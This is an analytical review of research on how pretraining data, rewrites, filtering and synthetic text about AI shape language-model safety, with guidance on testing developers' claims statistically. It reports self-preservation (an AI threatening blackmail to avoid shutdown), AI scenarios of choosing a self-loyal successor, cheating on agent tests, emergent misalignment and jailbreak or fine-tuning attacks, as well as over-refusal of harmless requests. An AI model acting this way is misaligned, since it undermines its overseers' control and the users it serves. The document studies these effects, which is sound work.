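*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Meta called self-improving pretraining, which changes only part of each document. It keeps an unsafe opening and has a stronger model rewrite the next 128 tokens so that the text continues more safely. Continuing safely from an unsafe opening is closer to what an assistant has to do when a user writes something harmful. As training goes on, another model compares the rewrite or the original text with attempts by the model being trained, and training reinforces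 whichever is best.

They first continued training a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model using a version of the method without rewrites. A judge model ranked 16 of the model's own attempts alongside the original text, and they trained the model to favour the best over the worst. Its average on safety tests rose from 76.9 to 91.1. Ordinary training on RedPajama, the web-heavy corpus that supplied the unsafe documents, gave 75.5, and ordinary training on a cleaner version of that corpus gave 77.0. Choosing a cleaner corpus therefore helped far less than training on the judge's choices. The model's average on standard tests rose slightly, from 47.6 to 49.1.

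They also trained models from scratch with rewrites, and the safety score rose from 85.2 to 97.5. Training on the rewrites alone reached 96.7, so nearly all of the gain came from the changed text. But a judge that checks only for unsafe content gives nonsense a perfect score. The baseline model, which scored 85.2, was rated safer than the original Llama 2 but won only 1.3% of comparisons with it on writing quality. In another test, a model's output had degraded into meaningless strings of words and symbols but still counted as "safe". The result from continued training is easier to trust because writing quality improved as well.

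### When the safety text has to appear

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when they added Maini and colleagues' data to a training run of 600 billion tokens. One model got the data from the start, while others trained only on safe pages for the first 20%, 60% or 100% of the run.

The best time to start depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest base models and instruction-trained models, while starting at 0% or 20% worked best after mathematics fine-tuning. With the decoding method that avoids the warning tag, starting at the beginning was generally best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. Against GCG attacks, however, that method worked best when the start was at 20% or 60%. The base models trained only on safe pages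 were the least safe.

The models that started later also saw less safety text in total, so timing wasn't the only difference between them. But more safety text didn't consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, looked at the very end of pretraining. They took a partly trained OLMo 2 1B model, which had seen 49 billion tokens, and trained copies on 500 million more tokens of different kinds. All the copies then got the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals, and the same DPO for general helpfulness. The DPO data didn't target safety, and every copy lost some of its refusals:

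| Last 500 million tokens | Harmful requests refused after supervised fine-tuning | Loss during DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No extra text | 87.6% | 37.8 points |
| Educational web pages | 89.5% | 32.2 points |
| Safety text | 88.2% | 24.0 points |

The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and criticism of those drafts. It had no effect on refusals at first, but the model trained on it kept more of them after the next stage of training. It also kept more after reinforcement learning on arithmetic, where the web-trained copy lost 16.9 points and the safety-trained copy lost 6.1. Neither a different selection of web pages nor mathematics text had this protective effect. Prose about how an AI should behave had no consistent effect, even though it contained more explicit refusals.

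The order of the training text mattered a great deal. A copy that saw web pages and then safety text had an average loss of about 21 points during DPO, compared with about 36 for a copy that saw the same two sets in the opposite order. This is compatible with the good results Sam and colleagues often got from starting early, because they kept safety text in the mix once they had added it, so their models were still seeing it at the end of pretraining.

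There are two reasons to be cautious about this protection. The safety-trained copy also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the answers were, so the copy seems to have kept a general tendency to refuse rather than a finer judgment about harm. The effect also shrank when the same 500 million tokens followed a longer training run. The difference from the web-trained copy was 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens, 3.0 after 504 billion (with a standard deviation of 4.5, so possibly no difference) and 0.5 after four trillion. A developer could compensate with more safety text, but keeping the original ratio in the longest run would take about 40 billion tokens, which Lu and colleagues didn't test.

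### Do these results conflict?

Li and colleagues added raw abuse to a corpus and Maini and colleagues rewrote it, but much of the apparent conflict in their advice disappears when the results are separated by training stage. Straight after pretraining, raw harmful text made models less safe. The 4chan text made Li and colleagues' base model more toxic, and in Maini and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded 44% of the time against the base model trained on ordinary web text and 11% of the time against the safety-pretrained one. Both groups found that, after later training, the model trained only on clean text did worse than the one that had seen unfiltered or toxic text.

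Li and colleagues mostly measured abusive language, while Maini and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests. A polite model may still explain how to steal a password, so neither result can replace the other.

The rewriting methods also leave some harmful text in the training data. Maini and colleagues' safest version kept harmful passages with warning tags inserted, Tan and colleagues kept the unsafe openings, and Lu and colleagues' safety text included unsafe drafts. In each case the model also learned something about what was wrong with the text or how to respond to it. Raw 4chan posts don't include this information, so post-training has to supply it. None of these experiments directly compared raw posts with labelled or rewritten ones, so it's unclear whether raw posts still help once a corpus contains the other kinds.

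*DANGERLENS* (2026) presents a more serious conflict, because it found that earlier exposure to harmful material made small aligned models easier to corrupt again. With 200 harmful examples, attacks succeeded 25.4% of the time on a half-billion-parameter model with earlier exposure and 18.5% of the time on one without. After adjusting for the models' different starting points, the gap was between 4.4 and 6.9 percentage points at the three doses tested. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' theory, since a clear internal direction for toxicity could help an attacker as well as a developer. If so, exposure would make more sense for a company that controls its model than for one that publishes the parameters.

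Results for one kind of harm may not carry over to another. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image generators produced more unsafe output as the amount of unsafe training data rose. A developer may want a model to learn to recognise insults but not to learn how to make weapons.

### Exposure to harmful text and scraping as such

These experiments are some evidence that exposure to harmful text can make a model safer after the right post-training. Developers who defend scraping need to show more broadly that collecting web text at scale makes models safer, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

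Longpre and colleagues came closest to testing the broader claim when they removed one kind of source at a time from The Pile. Toxic output fell most when they removed the Common Crawl pages, the books or OpenWeb (a set of web pages). Removing OpenWeb, for example, reduced toxic output by 5.2% and the model's ability to recognise toxicity by 1.5%. Removing Wikipedia raised toxic output by 4.2%. So for a base model, these web pages made output more toxic, relative to the rest of the corpus. They also helped the model recognise toxicity, but so did the books, so this benefit isn't specific to the web.

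The amounts of text that helped were also small in absolute terms. Li and colleagues' 10% model used roughly two billion tokens of 4chan text. Lu and colleagues' safety text had 219 million distinct tokens, drawn from research collections on toxicity, harmful requests and ethics. A developer could assemble that much from moderation records, licensed novels or its own red-teamers' work without crawling billions of pages. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, adding 500 million tokens of ordinary web pages reduced the loss of refusals by 5.6 points compared with adding no text, while adding safety text reduced it by 13.8 points.

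Scraped text may be more useful as raw material for rewriting. Maini and colleagues rewrote web pages into about 100 billion tokens of text. The web probably contains a wider range of harmful situations than a team could invent, but the researchers didn't try the same method on books or licensed forums, so it's unclear how much the web's variety contributed.

### How much safety comes from post-training?

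Post-training seems to account for nearly all of a finished assistant's safety on plain harmful requests. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, safety training cut the attack success rate of the model trained on ordinary web text from 44% to almost zero. The safety-pretrained model started with a lower rate but ended up at about the same level. Likewise, all of Lu and colleagues' copies refused about the same share of harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, whatever text they had been trained on just before it.

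Post-training makes a model safer only if it includes safety examples. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned their clean model on general instructions, its ToxiGen score hardly changed, going from 41.4 to 39.3. Training a model to be helpful can even make it less safe, as Lu and colleagues' DPO results show.

Pretraining matters more for how long the safety lasts. Maini and colleagues gave their models the same mathematics fine-tuning and found that changes to the pretraining text cut the attack success rate from 38.8% to 20.0%, without tags or safer decoding. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) presents its approach, which adds synthetic text about AI, as a complement to post-training. How much each stage contributes to a model's safety depends on what happens to the model afterwards.

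Fragile post-training is a bigger problem for models that other people can fine-tune, such as open-weight models, than for a chatbot that a company runs itself. The company can add more safety examples at the end of training and test the result before release, but a user who fine-tunes a model only to improve its arithmetic may remove many of its refusals without noticing.

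## What happens when text on dangerous subjects or on AI itself is removed or added?

Developers can make a model safer by changing a small, identifiable part of its training text. Removing pages about dangerous biology reduces a model's knowledge of the subject, with little loss of other abilities. Adding stories about well-behaved AI improves a model's choices in written tests about AI, though it is doubtful how much this improves its behavior in real tasks. The main experiments compare these models with ones trained on about the same amount of less carefully selected web text. The results therefore support choosing text well, but give little support to the idea that collecting more of it makes models safer.

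### Removing dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of mostly web text, some with and some without biology pages that could help someone make a weapon.

Their filter began with papers that experts had already linked to biological threats. A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from these papers that rarely appear in ordinary text. The filter either deleted any document containing at least two of the terms or passed it to a small classifier, which classified the text itself. The keyword list alone removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. The team replaced the removed documents with other text, so every model trained on the same number of tokens. Even the version of the filter that needed the most computation added less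 than 1% to the total.

They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public exam on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% just by always choosing the longest answer, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which they never showed the model the options together, and instead checked which answer it assigned the highest probability.

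| Filter | Biothreat exam, multiple choice | Biothreat exam, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, with the classifier added in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, which scores about 25% on both versions of the exam. On the multiple-choice version, the keyword filter cut the model's margin above chance by about 42%, so the model either kept some knowledge or was still good at eliminating wrong options.

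General ability hardly changed. Nearly all of the gain in the last two rows' averages comes from one test of predicting the last word of a passage. With one training run per filter, that gain could easily be luck, so it doesn't show that deleting virology improves a model.

The filter also removed a lot of legitimate biology. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) criticises the method for this. The relevant share was probably even lower in the real corpus. When the team deleted only documents that the classifier rated more likely than not to be relevant, the filter removed 0.94% of the main corpus instead of 8.42%. Losing the rest would barely change a model's scores on general exams, but a vaccine researcher using the model might notice the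 gap.

### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone can retrain a model whose parameters are public, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge their filter had kept out. They fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers like those they had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best post-training methods they tried. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the post-training protection. The experiments with harmless mathematics training showed the same weakness in refusals.

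Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that removing the protection would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already has suitable text. But the exam and the paper collections that came with it cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think that good data would be harder for an attacker to get than computing.

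Maiwald and colleagues trained models to predict protein sequences and left viral proteins out of the training data. Filtering hurt performance on viral proteins more as the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, while performance on other proteins stayed about the same. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model. The experiment is only an analogy for web-scraped text, since protein sequences come from databases, but it suggests that filtering is a weak barrier when the missing data is easy to download.

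Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A model with web search could find such an abstract itself. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of a subject, made models much worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of defences the team tested worked when they both fine-tuned a model and gave it the text.

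If the answer is one search away, a person could find it without the model, so this weakness hurts the case for filtering less than it seems to. A company that runs its own model could even benefit from the weakness by giving vetted scientists access to a restricted database and everyone else only the filtered model.

### Anthropic's filter and later work

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, targeted text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small language model, fine-tuned on examples of harmful and harmless text, scored every document, and the team removed those above a threshold. Accuracy on a harmful-knowledge exam fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, which is correct only relative to chance:

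(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove. Chen and colleagues don't report how much text they deleted, and left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

Their most useful finding may be that developers can't show a filter works by reporting only its classifier's accuracy. A classifier made by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at sorting artificial examples of harmful and harmless text. But when the team added it as a second check on real web pages, the resulting model scored slightly *higher* on the harmful exam than a model trained without any filter. The artificial examples evidently didn't resemble the pages closely enough.

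Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing individual words instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, since their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to learn much that was dangerous. In the strictest version, they replaced medical passages with a placeholder and kept the rest of each page. They measured the effect as a slowdown:

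slowdown = compute used with filtered text / compute needed with unfiltered text to reach the same medical loss

For the largest model, removing documents caused a slowdown by a factor of about 30, and removing tokens caused one of more than 7,000. These ratios look enormous partly because loss falls slowly with compute. But the exam results also suggest that the filtering worked, with scores near chance on two medical exams, slightly lower scores in biology and no noticeable change in other sciences. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging because a larger model might instead have learned more from the few passages that the filter missed.

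The word-level filter even made the model easier to train to refuse medical questions. After training on examples, this model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. But the model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

The word-level result seems to conflict with the finding that models trained without toxic text are harder to correct. Rathi and Radford argue that to refuse medical questions, a model only has to separate what it has seen from what it hasn't. Insults consist of words that appear throughout its training data, so it needs examples to tell an insult from a joke. O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish between knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, and tendencies such as rudeness, which require no special facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*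 (2026) also concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), filtering whole fields of science or engineering seems to give durable protection, but filtering niche scientific topics does not. This may be a problem because the most dangerous knowledge might well be niche. A developer could remove all of virology to be safe, but that would harm legitimate users much more than a narrower filter would.

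Other researchers have tried to strengthen filtering or to avoid deleting any text. *DETER* (2026) adds training steps that suppress the unwanted subject, and found that these worked much better with filtering than without it. Its models had at most about a billion parameters, and it too used medicine as a stand-in. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) confines risky knowledge to separate modules, which Anthropic says developers can switch on or off. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to use such knowledge only after a special token that the developer's software inserts. This suits a developer that keeps control of its model, but anyone with a copy of the parameters could also insert the token.

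None of this depends on whether the text was scraped. O'Brien and colleagues defined their target using papers from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and the openly licensed Common Pile has its own PubMed section. A developer that gave up web scraping and trained on open scientific papers could produce a model with more knowledge of dangerous biology, and would need the same kind of filter.

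### What developers say they filter

Developers report some filtering of training data but give few details. According to OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says more generally that it uses safety classifiers to reduce harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors. In a public summary written for European regulators, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's audiovisual training data as "filtered for quality and safety". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms for the future.

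These statements show that safety filtering has become normal, but outsiders can't tell from them what a filter removed or whether it changed the model. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. *Position* (2026) argues that the methods for removing hazardous knowledge would work just as well for removing historical events or political views. Secrecy makes that risk harder to check too. A published list of the subjects a company filters would help with both problems without revealing the deleted text.

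### Adding and removing text about AI

Web text also describes AI itself, in science fiction, news reports and research on how AI could go wrong. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues tested whether such text affects how a model behaves when it is told that it is an AI. They used the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* as their baseline and trained three more with the same design. For one, they used a keyword list to remove most text about AI, roughly 9% of the main corpus. For the other two, they kept the web text and added synthetic news articles, textbook chapters, film plots and other documents, which made up about 1% of the training tokens. These documents showed an AI in a high-stakes situation, behaving badly in one model's set and well in the other's.

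The test had 4,174 questions, each with two options. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The team had written synthetic documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and none for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option:

| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
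|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the most relevant to scraped data. This model made worse choices when trained with ordinary web text about AI than when most of that text was removed. Adding good examples, which were synthetic, helped far more than removing bad ones.

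Post-training reduced the differences but did not erase them. All four models got the same instruction training, including ordinary safety examples. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the baseline chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, and the model with good examples chose it 9% of the time. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the baseline, much as the model trained on 4chan posts became less toxic after correction than the model trained on clean data.

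Adding the good examples lowered general ability, though Tice and colleagues describe the effect as minor. The average over seven tests fell from 49% to 45%, but scores fell more on easy science questions (from 85% to 74%) and everyday physical tasks (from 66% to 55%). The team couldn't afford to repeat the runs, so some of this may be due to chance. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining lowered the average by about half as much and kept most of the benefit.

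### Does the model take on a role or imitate similar text?

The proposed mechanism is that a model trained on the web learns to imitate many kinds of writers and characters, often called personas, because predicting a text is easier if you can tell who is writing it. When post-training or a prompt gives the model the role of an AI assistant, it draws on descriptions of AI assistants in its training text. If most of the AIs in that text lie and scheme, the assistant might too.

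In a well-known test, Claude Opus 4 was placed in a fictional company and, when it was about to be shut down, threatened to reveal an executive's affair. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic thinks the main cause was internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. This is a hypothesis, and the news site Silicon Canals corrected an article that had presented it as proven. To test it, Anthropic would have to train a comparable model without that text and put it in the same situation.

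Tice and colleagues' test may just measure imitation of similar text. For each matched question, the model had seen on average about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced much the same choice and chose well, so it may simply have learned how such stories end. The good examples also helped on the unmatched questions, which is some evidence against this explanation. But those questions are also short scenarios about AI safety with one good and one bad option, so the task is not very different. The bad examples had no effect on the unmatched questions, as we would expect if the model were imitating similar text.

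OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) put this to a harder test. The researchers trained copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models, on roughly 340 million tokens of either the good or the bad documents. They then trained each copy, and one that had seen neither set, to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On the original questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together. In most conversation tests, the copies trained on good and bad documents scored similarly, and at least as well as the copy that had seen neither. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as programming problems it could pass only by cheating, the three copies did about equally well on average.

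This is strong evidence against expecting these particular documents to improve a model's conduct. It is weaker evidence against the general idea, since OpenAI added the documents only after pretraining and used a fairly small amount. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about AI alignment, whether the outcomes it describes are good or bad, may make the subject more salient to a model and help it learn from later training.

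Timing may explain part of the disagreement. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of pretraining documents. In each comment, an assistant judged the preceding text against a written set of principles. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining and another only at the end, and the researchers matched the text that the two models learned to predict. All the models then had identical post-training. Only early insertion improved the models' choices in moral dilemmas that the training hadn't covered. Its advantage over late insertion was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points for a model with three billion parameters that was trained on five times as much text. Late insertion was enough to make the models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts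 meant to get around a model's refusals.

These results are more persuasive than those from stories with happy endings, because the comments appeared in documents on all sorts of subjects. But the dilemmas were still two-option questions, and the benefit shrank when post-training didn't use the same persona. Two model sizes are also too few to establish a trend. A post from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls pretraining "a minority influence" on a model's alignment and predicts that post-training will matter much more. OpenAI's agent tests fit that view, though nobody has yet run them on a large model trained on such comments from the start.

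### Narrow data with broad effects

Fine-tuning experiments show that a little text on one subject can change a model's behaviour on many others. Betley and colleagues (2025) took models already trained as assistants and fine-tuned them on code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. This fits the persona theory, since an assistant that gives users unsafe code without warning them resembles a character who means harm.

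The effect can be hard to detect and to prevent by filtering data. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), further training on harmless conversations made misaligned models look better on standard tests, but they still gave misaligned answers when the prompt was about coding. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can cause misaligned behaviour even when every example is acceptable in its original context, so checking examples one at a time may not be enough. Good examples in pretraining don't seem to prevent the problem either, since Tice and colleagues tried this and got negative results.

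Experiments that fine-tune models on insecure code do not show that insecure code on the web makes models malicious. In fine-tuning, the bad code comes in one concentrated block after the model has learned to act as an assistant, and every example presents the code as the assistant's own work. In pretraining, the same kind of code is scattered among trillions of tokens from millions of authors, many of whom just made mistakes, and none of it is presented as the model's own work. Post-training can then correct much of any bad behavior that results. To find out whether insecure code in pretraining does any harm, researchers would have to remove it from a corpus and retrain the model, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology text.

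## How can a developer's claim be tested?

On its page about training data, Meta says it selects datasets to help its models handle language and images "in a way that is accurate, relevant and safe". It credits public and licensed data with "the breadth and quality needed for general intelligence". These are statements of purpose, and only an ablation, in which a model is retrained without some of the data, can show whether the data has the intended effect. Meta could run one far more easily than anyone outside the company. Outsiders can learn something by studying a finished model, and much more if its developer publishes the corpus, but such study can't fully replace retraining.

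### The developer's own test

The developer should first state its claim in a way that a test could show to be false. "Web data makes our models accurate and safe" might become "Replacing our scraped pages with openly licensed text, at the same number of training tokens, lowers closed-book accuracy by at least two points and raises the share of harmful answers by at least one point." This version specifies the baseline, the measures and the size of the effect, which the developer needs to set before it sees any results. If it compares two equally good models on 20 independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 95% confidence level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

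Three corpora would answer most of the questions:

- The usual corpus is whatever the developer trains on now.
- The substitute corpus replaces the scraped pages with other text, repeated where there isn't enough of it.
- The short corpus leaves the scraped pages out and puts nothing in their place.

The gap in results between models trained on the usual corpus and the short one measures what the developer would lose if it stopped scraping and changed nothing else. Comparing the usual corpus with the substitute keeps the amount of training the same, so that gap measures how much scraped pages add over the best available alternative.

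A company that spends billions on data centres can afford such a test. Training a model with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations by the formula C = 6ND. A graphics processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 417 hours, which costs roughly $1,000 at $2.50 an hour. Three runs on each of the three corpora would cost about $9,000. One run per corpus with seven billion parameters and 140 billion tokens would add about $30,000. Staff time and failed runs would add to the total.

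Every model should then get the same post-training, with the same instructions and safety examples. However, the developer probably tuned its post-training recipe on models trained with web text, which gives such models an advantage. Allowing an equal amount of tuning for each corpus would be fairer. The developer should also repeat the safety tests after some harmless fine-tuning, since several experiments with harmful text found differences only at that point.

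Accuracy and safety belong in the same table, since a model trained without web pages might give fewer harmful answers only because it knows less chemistry. For each model, the table should show the share of factual questions it gets right, the share it gets wrong, the share of harmful requests it carries out and the share of harmless requests it refuses.

### How much of a difference is noise?

MMLU, the large multiple-choice exam, has 14,042 test questions. If a model gets a fraction p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

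√(p(1 − p)/n)

A benchmark score's standard error is roughly how much the score would vary if someone drew a new set of similar questions. At 50% accuracy it is 0.42 points. The errors of two models combine, so the standard error of the difference between them is 0.42 × √2, or 0.60 points. To tell the models apart at 95% confidence, the difference has to be 1.96 times that, or about 1.2 points. DataComp-LM reports a rise from 51.8% to 52.7% after leaked questions were deleted, but a 0.9-point difference could be due to chance. For a developer to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the true gap has to be about 1.7 points.

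Both models answer the same questions, so the developer can detect a smaller difference without more testing by comparing their results question by question. Only the questions that exactly one model gets right help show which model is better. If these make up 20% of the questions, the threshold falls from 1.2 points to about 0.7. An outsider who sees only the two totals can't make this comparison.

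Safety tests usually have fewer prompts and rarer failures. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 5% of 1,000 prompts and another to 3.5%, so 50 answers against 35. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.05 × 0.95/1000 + 0.035 × 0.965/1000) ≈ 0.9 points

The observed gap of 1.5 points is only 1.7 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 3.3 points. These totals are not enough to conclude that the second model is safer, even though a company could truthfully advertise "30% fewer harmful answers". An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size would require about 2,800 prompts per model.

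Results for individual prompts could still settle the matter. If both models failed on 25 of the prompts, then only the first failed on 25 others and only the second failed on 10. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 less than 2% of the time. A developer that publishes prompt-by-prompt results therefore lets others draw firmer conclusions from the same test.

The calculations so far account only for the choice of test questions. Two models trained on the same corpus can also score differently because they start from different random numbers and see the text in a different order, and adding test questions does not reduce this variation. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, and the developer trains k models on each corpus, the standard error of the difference between the averages is s√(2/k). With s at 0.5 points and three runs per corpus, the standard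 error is 0.41 points. Because three runs per corpus give only a rough estimate of s, the standard error should be multiplied by 2.78 rather than 1.96, so a difference must exceed about 1.1 points to be significant at the 5% level. With five runs per corpus, this threshold falls to about 0.7 points.

### How far do small models predict large ones?

Developers are unlikely to train their largest models twice to test a claim, so the test has to use smaller ones. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues measured how well this works by training models on 25 corpora, at sizes up to one billion parameters, with up to 100 billion tokens and three random seeds. For about 80% of pairs of corpora, the one that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at one billion.

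An 80% success rate at picking the better of two corpora is useful to a developer choosing among many, but less reassuring to a regulator deciding about one pair. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so that rate means about 60 wrong choices. The mistakes are presumably concentrated among corpora that are nearly equal, and disputes about whether a corpus is necessary are likely to involve such corpora too. None of the eight methods that fitted scaling laws across several model sizes gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one small size.

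How well small models predict the better corpus depends partly on how they are scored. A small model may get a question wrong whichever corpus it was trained on, but give the right answer a higher probability with one of them. When Magnusson and colleagues scored small models by these probabilities instead of counting right answers, they could predict the better corpus on several benchmarks, including MMLU, more than 80% of the time with 0.01% of the compute of the target models. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that small-scale decisions are more reliable on benchmarks where models differ a lot relative to the random variation during training.

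A more recent objection is that comparing corpora under identical training settings isn't necessarily fair, because the best settings depend on the corpus. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that the ranking of two corpora can flip after a minor change to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Their simple remedy is to train the small models with a lower learning rate, which made the small-scale rankings agree better with those of properly tuned larger models.

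A model with one billion parameters is also very small compared with a commercial model. If the K2 Team's projection is right, a test that stopped at 1.5 billion parameters would have led to the wrong choice of data mix. Small models are especially unreliable for predicting what larger models will learn about rare facts and dangerous knowledge, because they learn so little of either. A null result in these areas at one billion parameters is almost no evidence about a model a hundred times larger.

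### Contamination checks

Contamination is a particular problem in this kind of test because it favours the model trained on scraped pages. Test questions seldom appear in old books or court opinions, so that model is more likely to have been trained on them.

The usual check is to search the corpus for long runs of words that also appear in the test, then delete the matching documents. Developers should do this to every corpus in the comparison. This search misses paraphrases and translations. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on reworded test questions, scored about as well as GPT-4 on those benchmarks. A developer can also delete too much, because removing every page that states a tested fact removes the knowledge that web text is supposed to contribute.

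Questions written after the newest page in any of the corpora avoid both problems, as long as they are about things that were already true when the crawler ran. A developer can also compare the web-trained model's lead on old published questions with its lead on new ones of similar difficulty. If the lead is six points on the old questions and two on the new, contamination probably explains most of the lead on the old ones.

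### Tests that don't need retraining

Influence functions estimate what would happen if a document were removed, without removing it. For a model trained on n documents, the change in the loss on a test question q after removing document z is approximately

(1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss on the document fastest, and ∇L(q) is the same for the question. H describes how the training loss curves around the finished model. If the two directions are similar, learning the document also helped with the question, so removing the document would raise the loss on the question. For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers must approximate it.

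In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic estimated how training documents influenced the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters. A document that strongly influenced a sentence had almost no influence once the researchers reversed the order of the key phrases. The method requires access to the model's parameters and the candidate documents, which in practice limits it to the developer or to fully open models. It also assumes a small change to the training data. In much simpler models, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found that estimates for large groups of examples ranked the groups well but were often far off in size. Web data is a very large group, so the method may misjudge how much a model needs it.

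A related method, fact tracing, searches for the training passages behind a particular fact. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, using a model with eight billion parameters and a corpus of 160 billion tokens. Their influence method was better than keyword search at finding passages that changed the model's answer, but worse at finding passages that state the fact. A publisher that finds the fact in its own archive therefore has not shown that the archive was the model's source, because the model may have learned the fact from a different page.

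OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that Liu, Blanton and colleagues described in 2025, takes an answer from one of the institute's open models and, within seconds, finds passages that appear word for word in the training data. Anyone can use it, but only because the institute publishes the whole corpus. A match doesn't show that the model learned the passage from the matching page, since thousands of pages may contain it, and the tool can't find pages that the model has paraphrased.

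With a closed model, an outsider can look for a natural experiment, as *Cloze Encounters* did with pirated books. Robots.txt files may provide another. Suppose a group of medical sites blocked AI crawlers in 2024 and a similar group did not. If successive models from the same developer improve by two points on questions about new articles from the first group and by five points on questions about the second, the block may have reduced the improvement by three points. The comparison requires only the finished models and public dates. It fails if other sites copied the blocked articles, if the developer bought a licence, or if the sites that blocked crawlers already differed in some other way.

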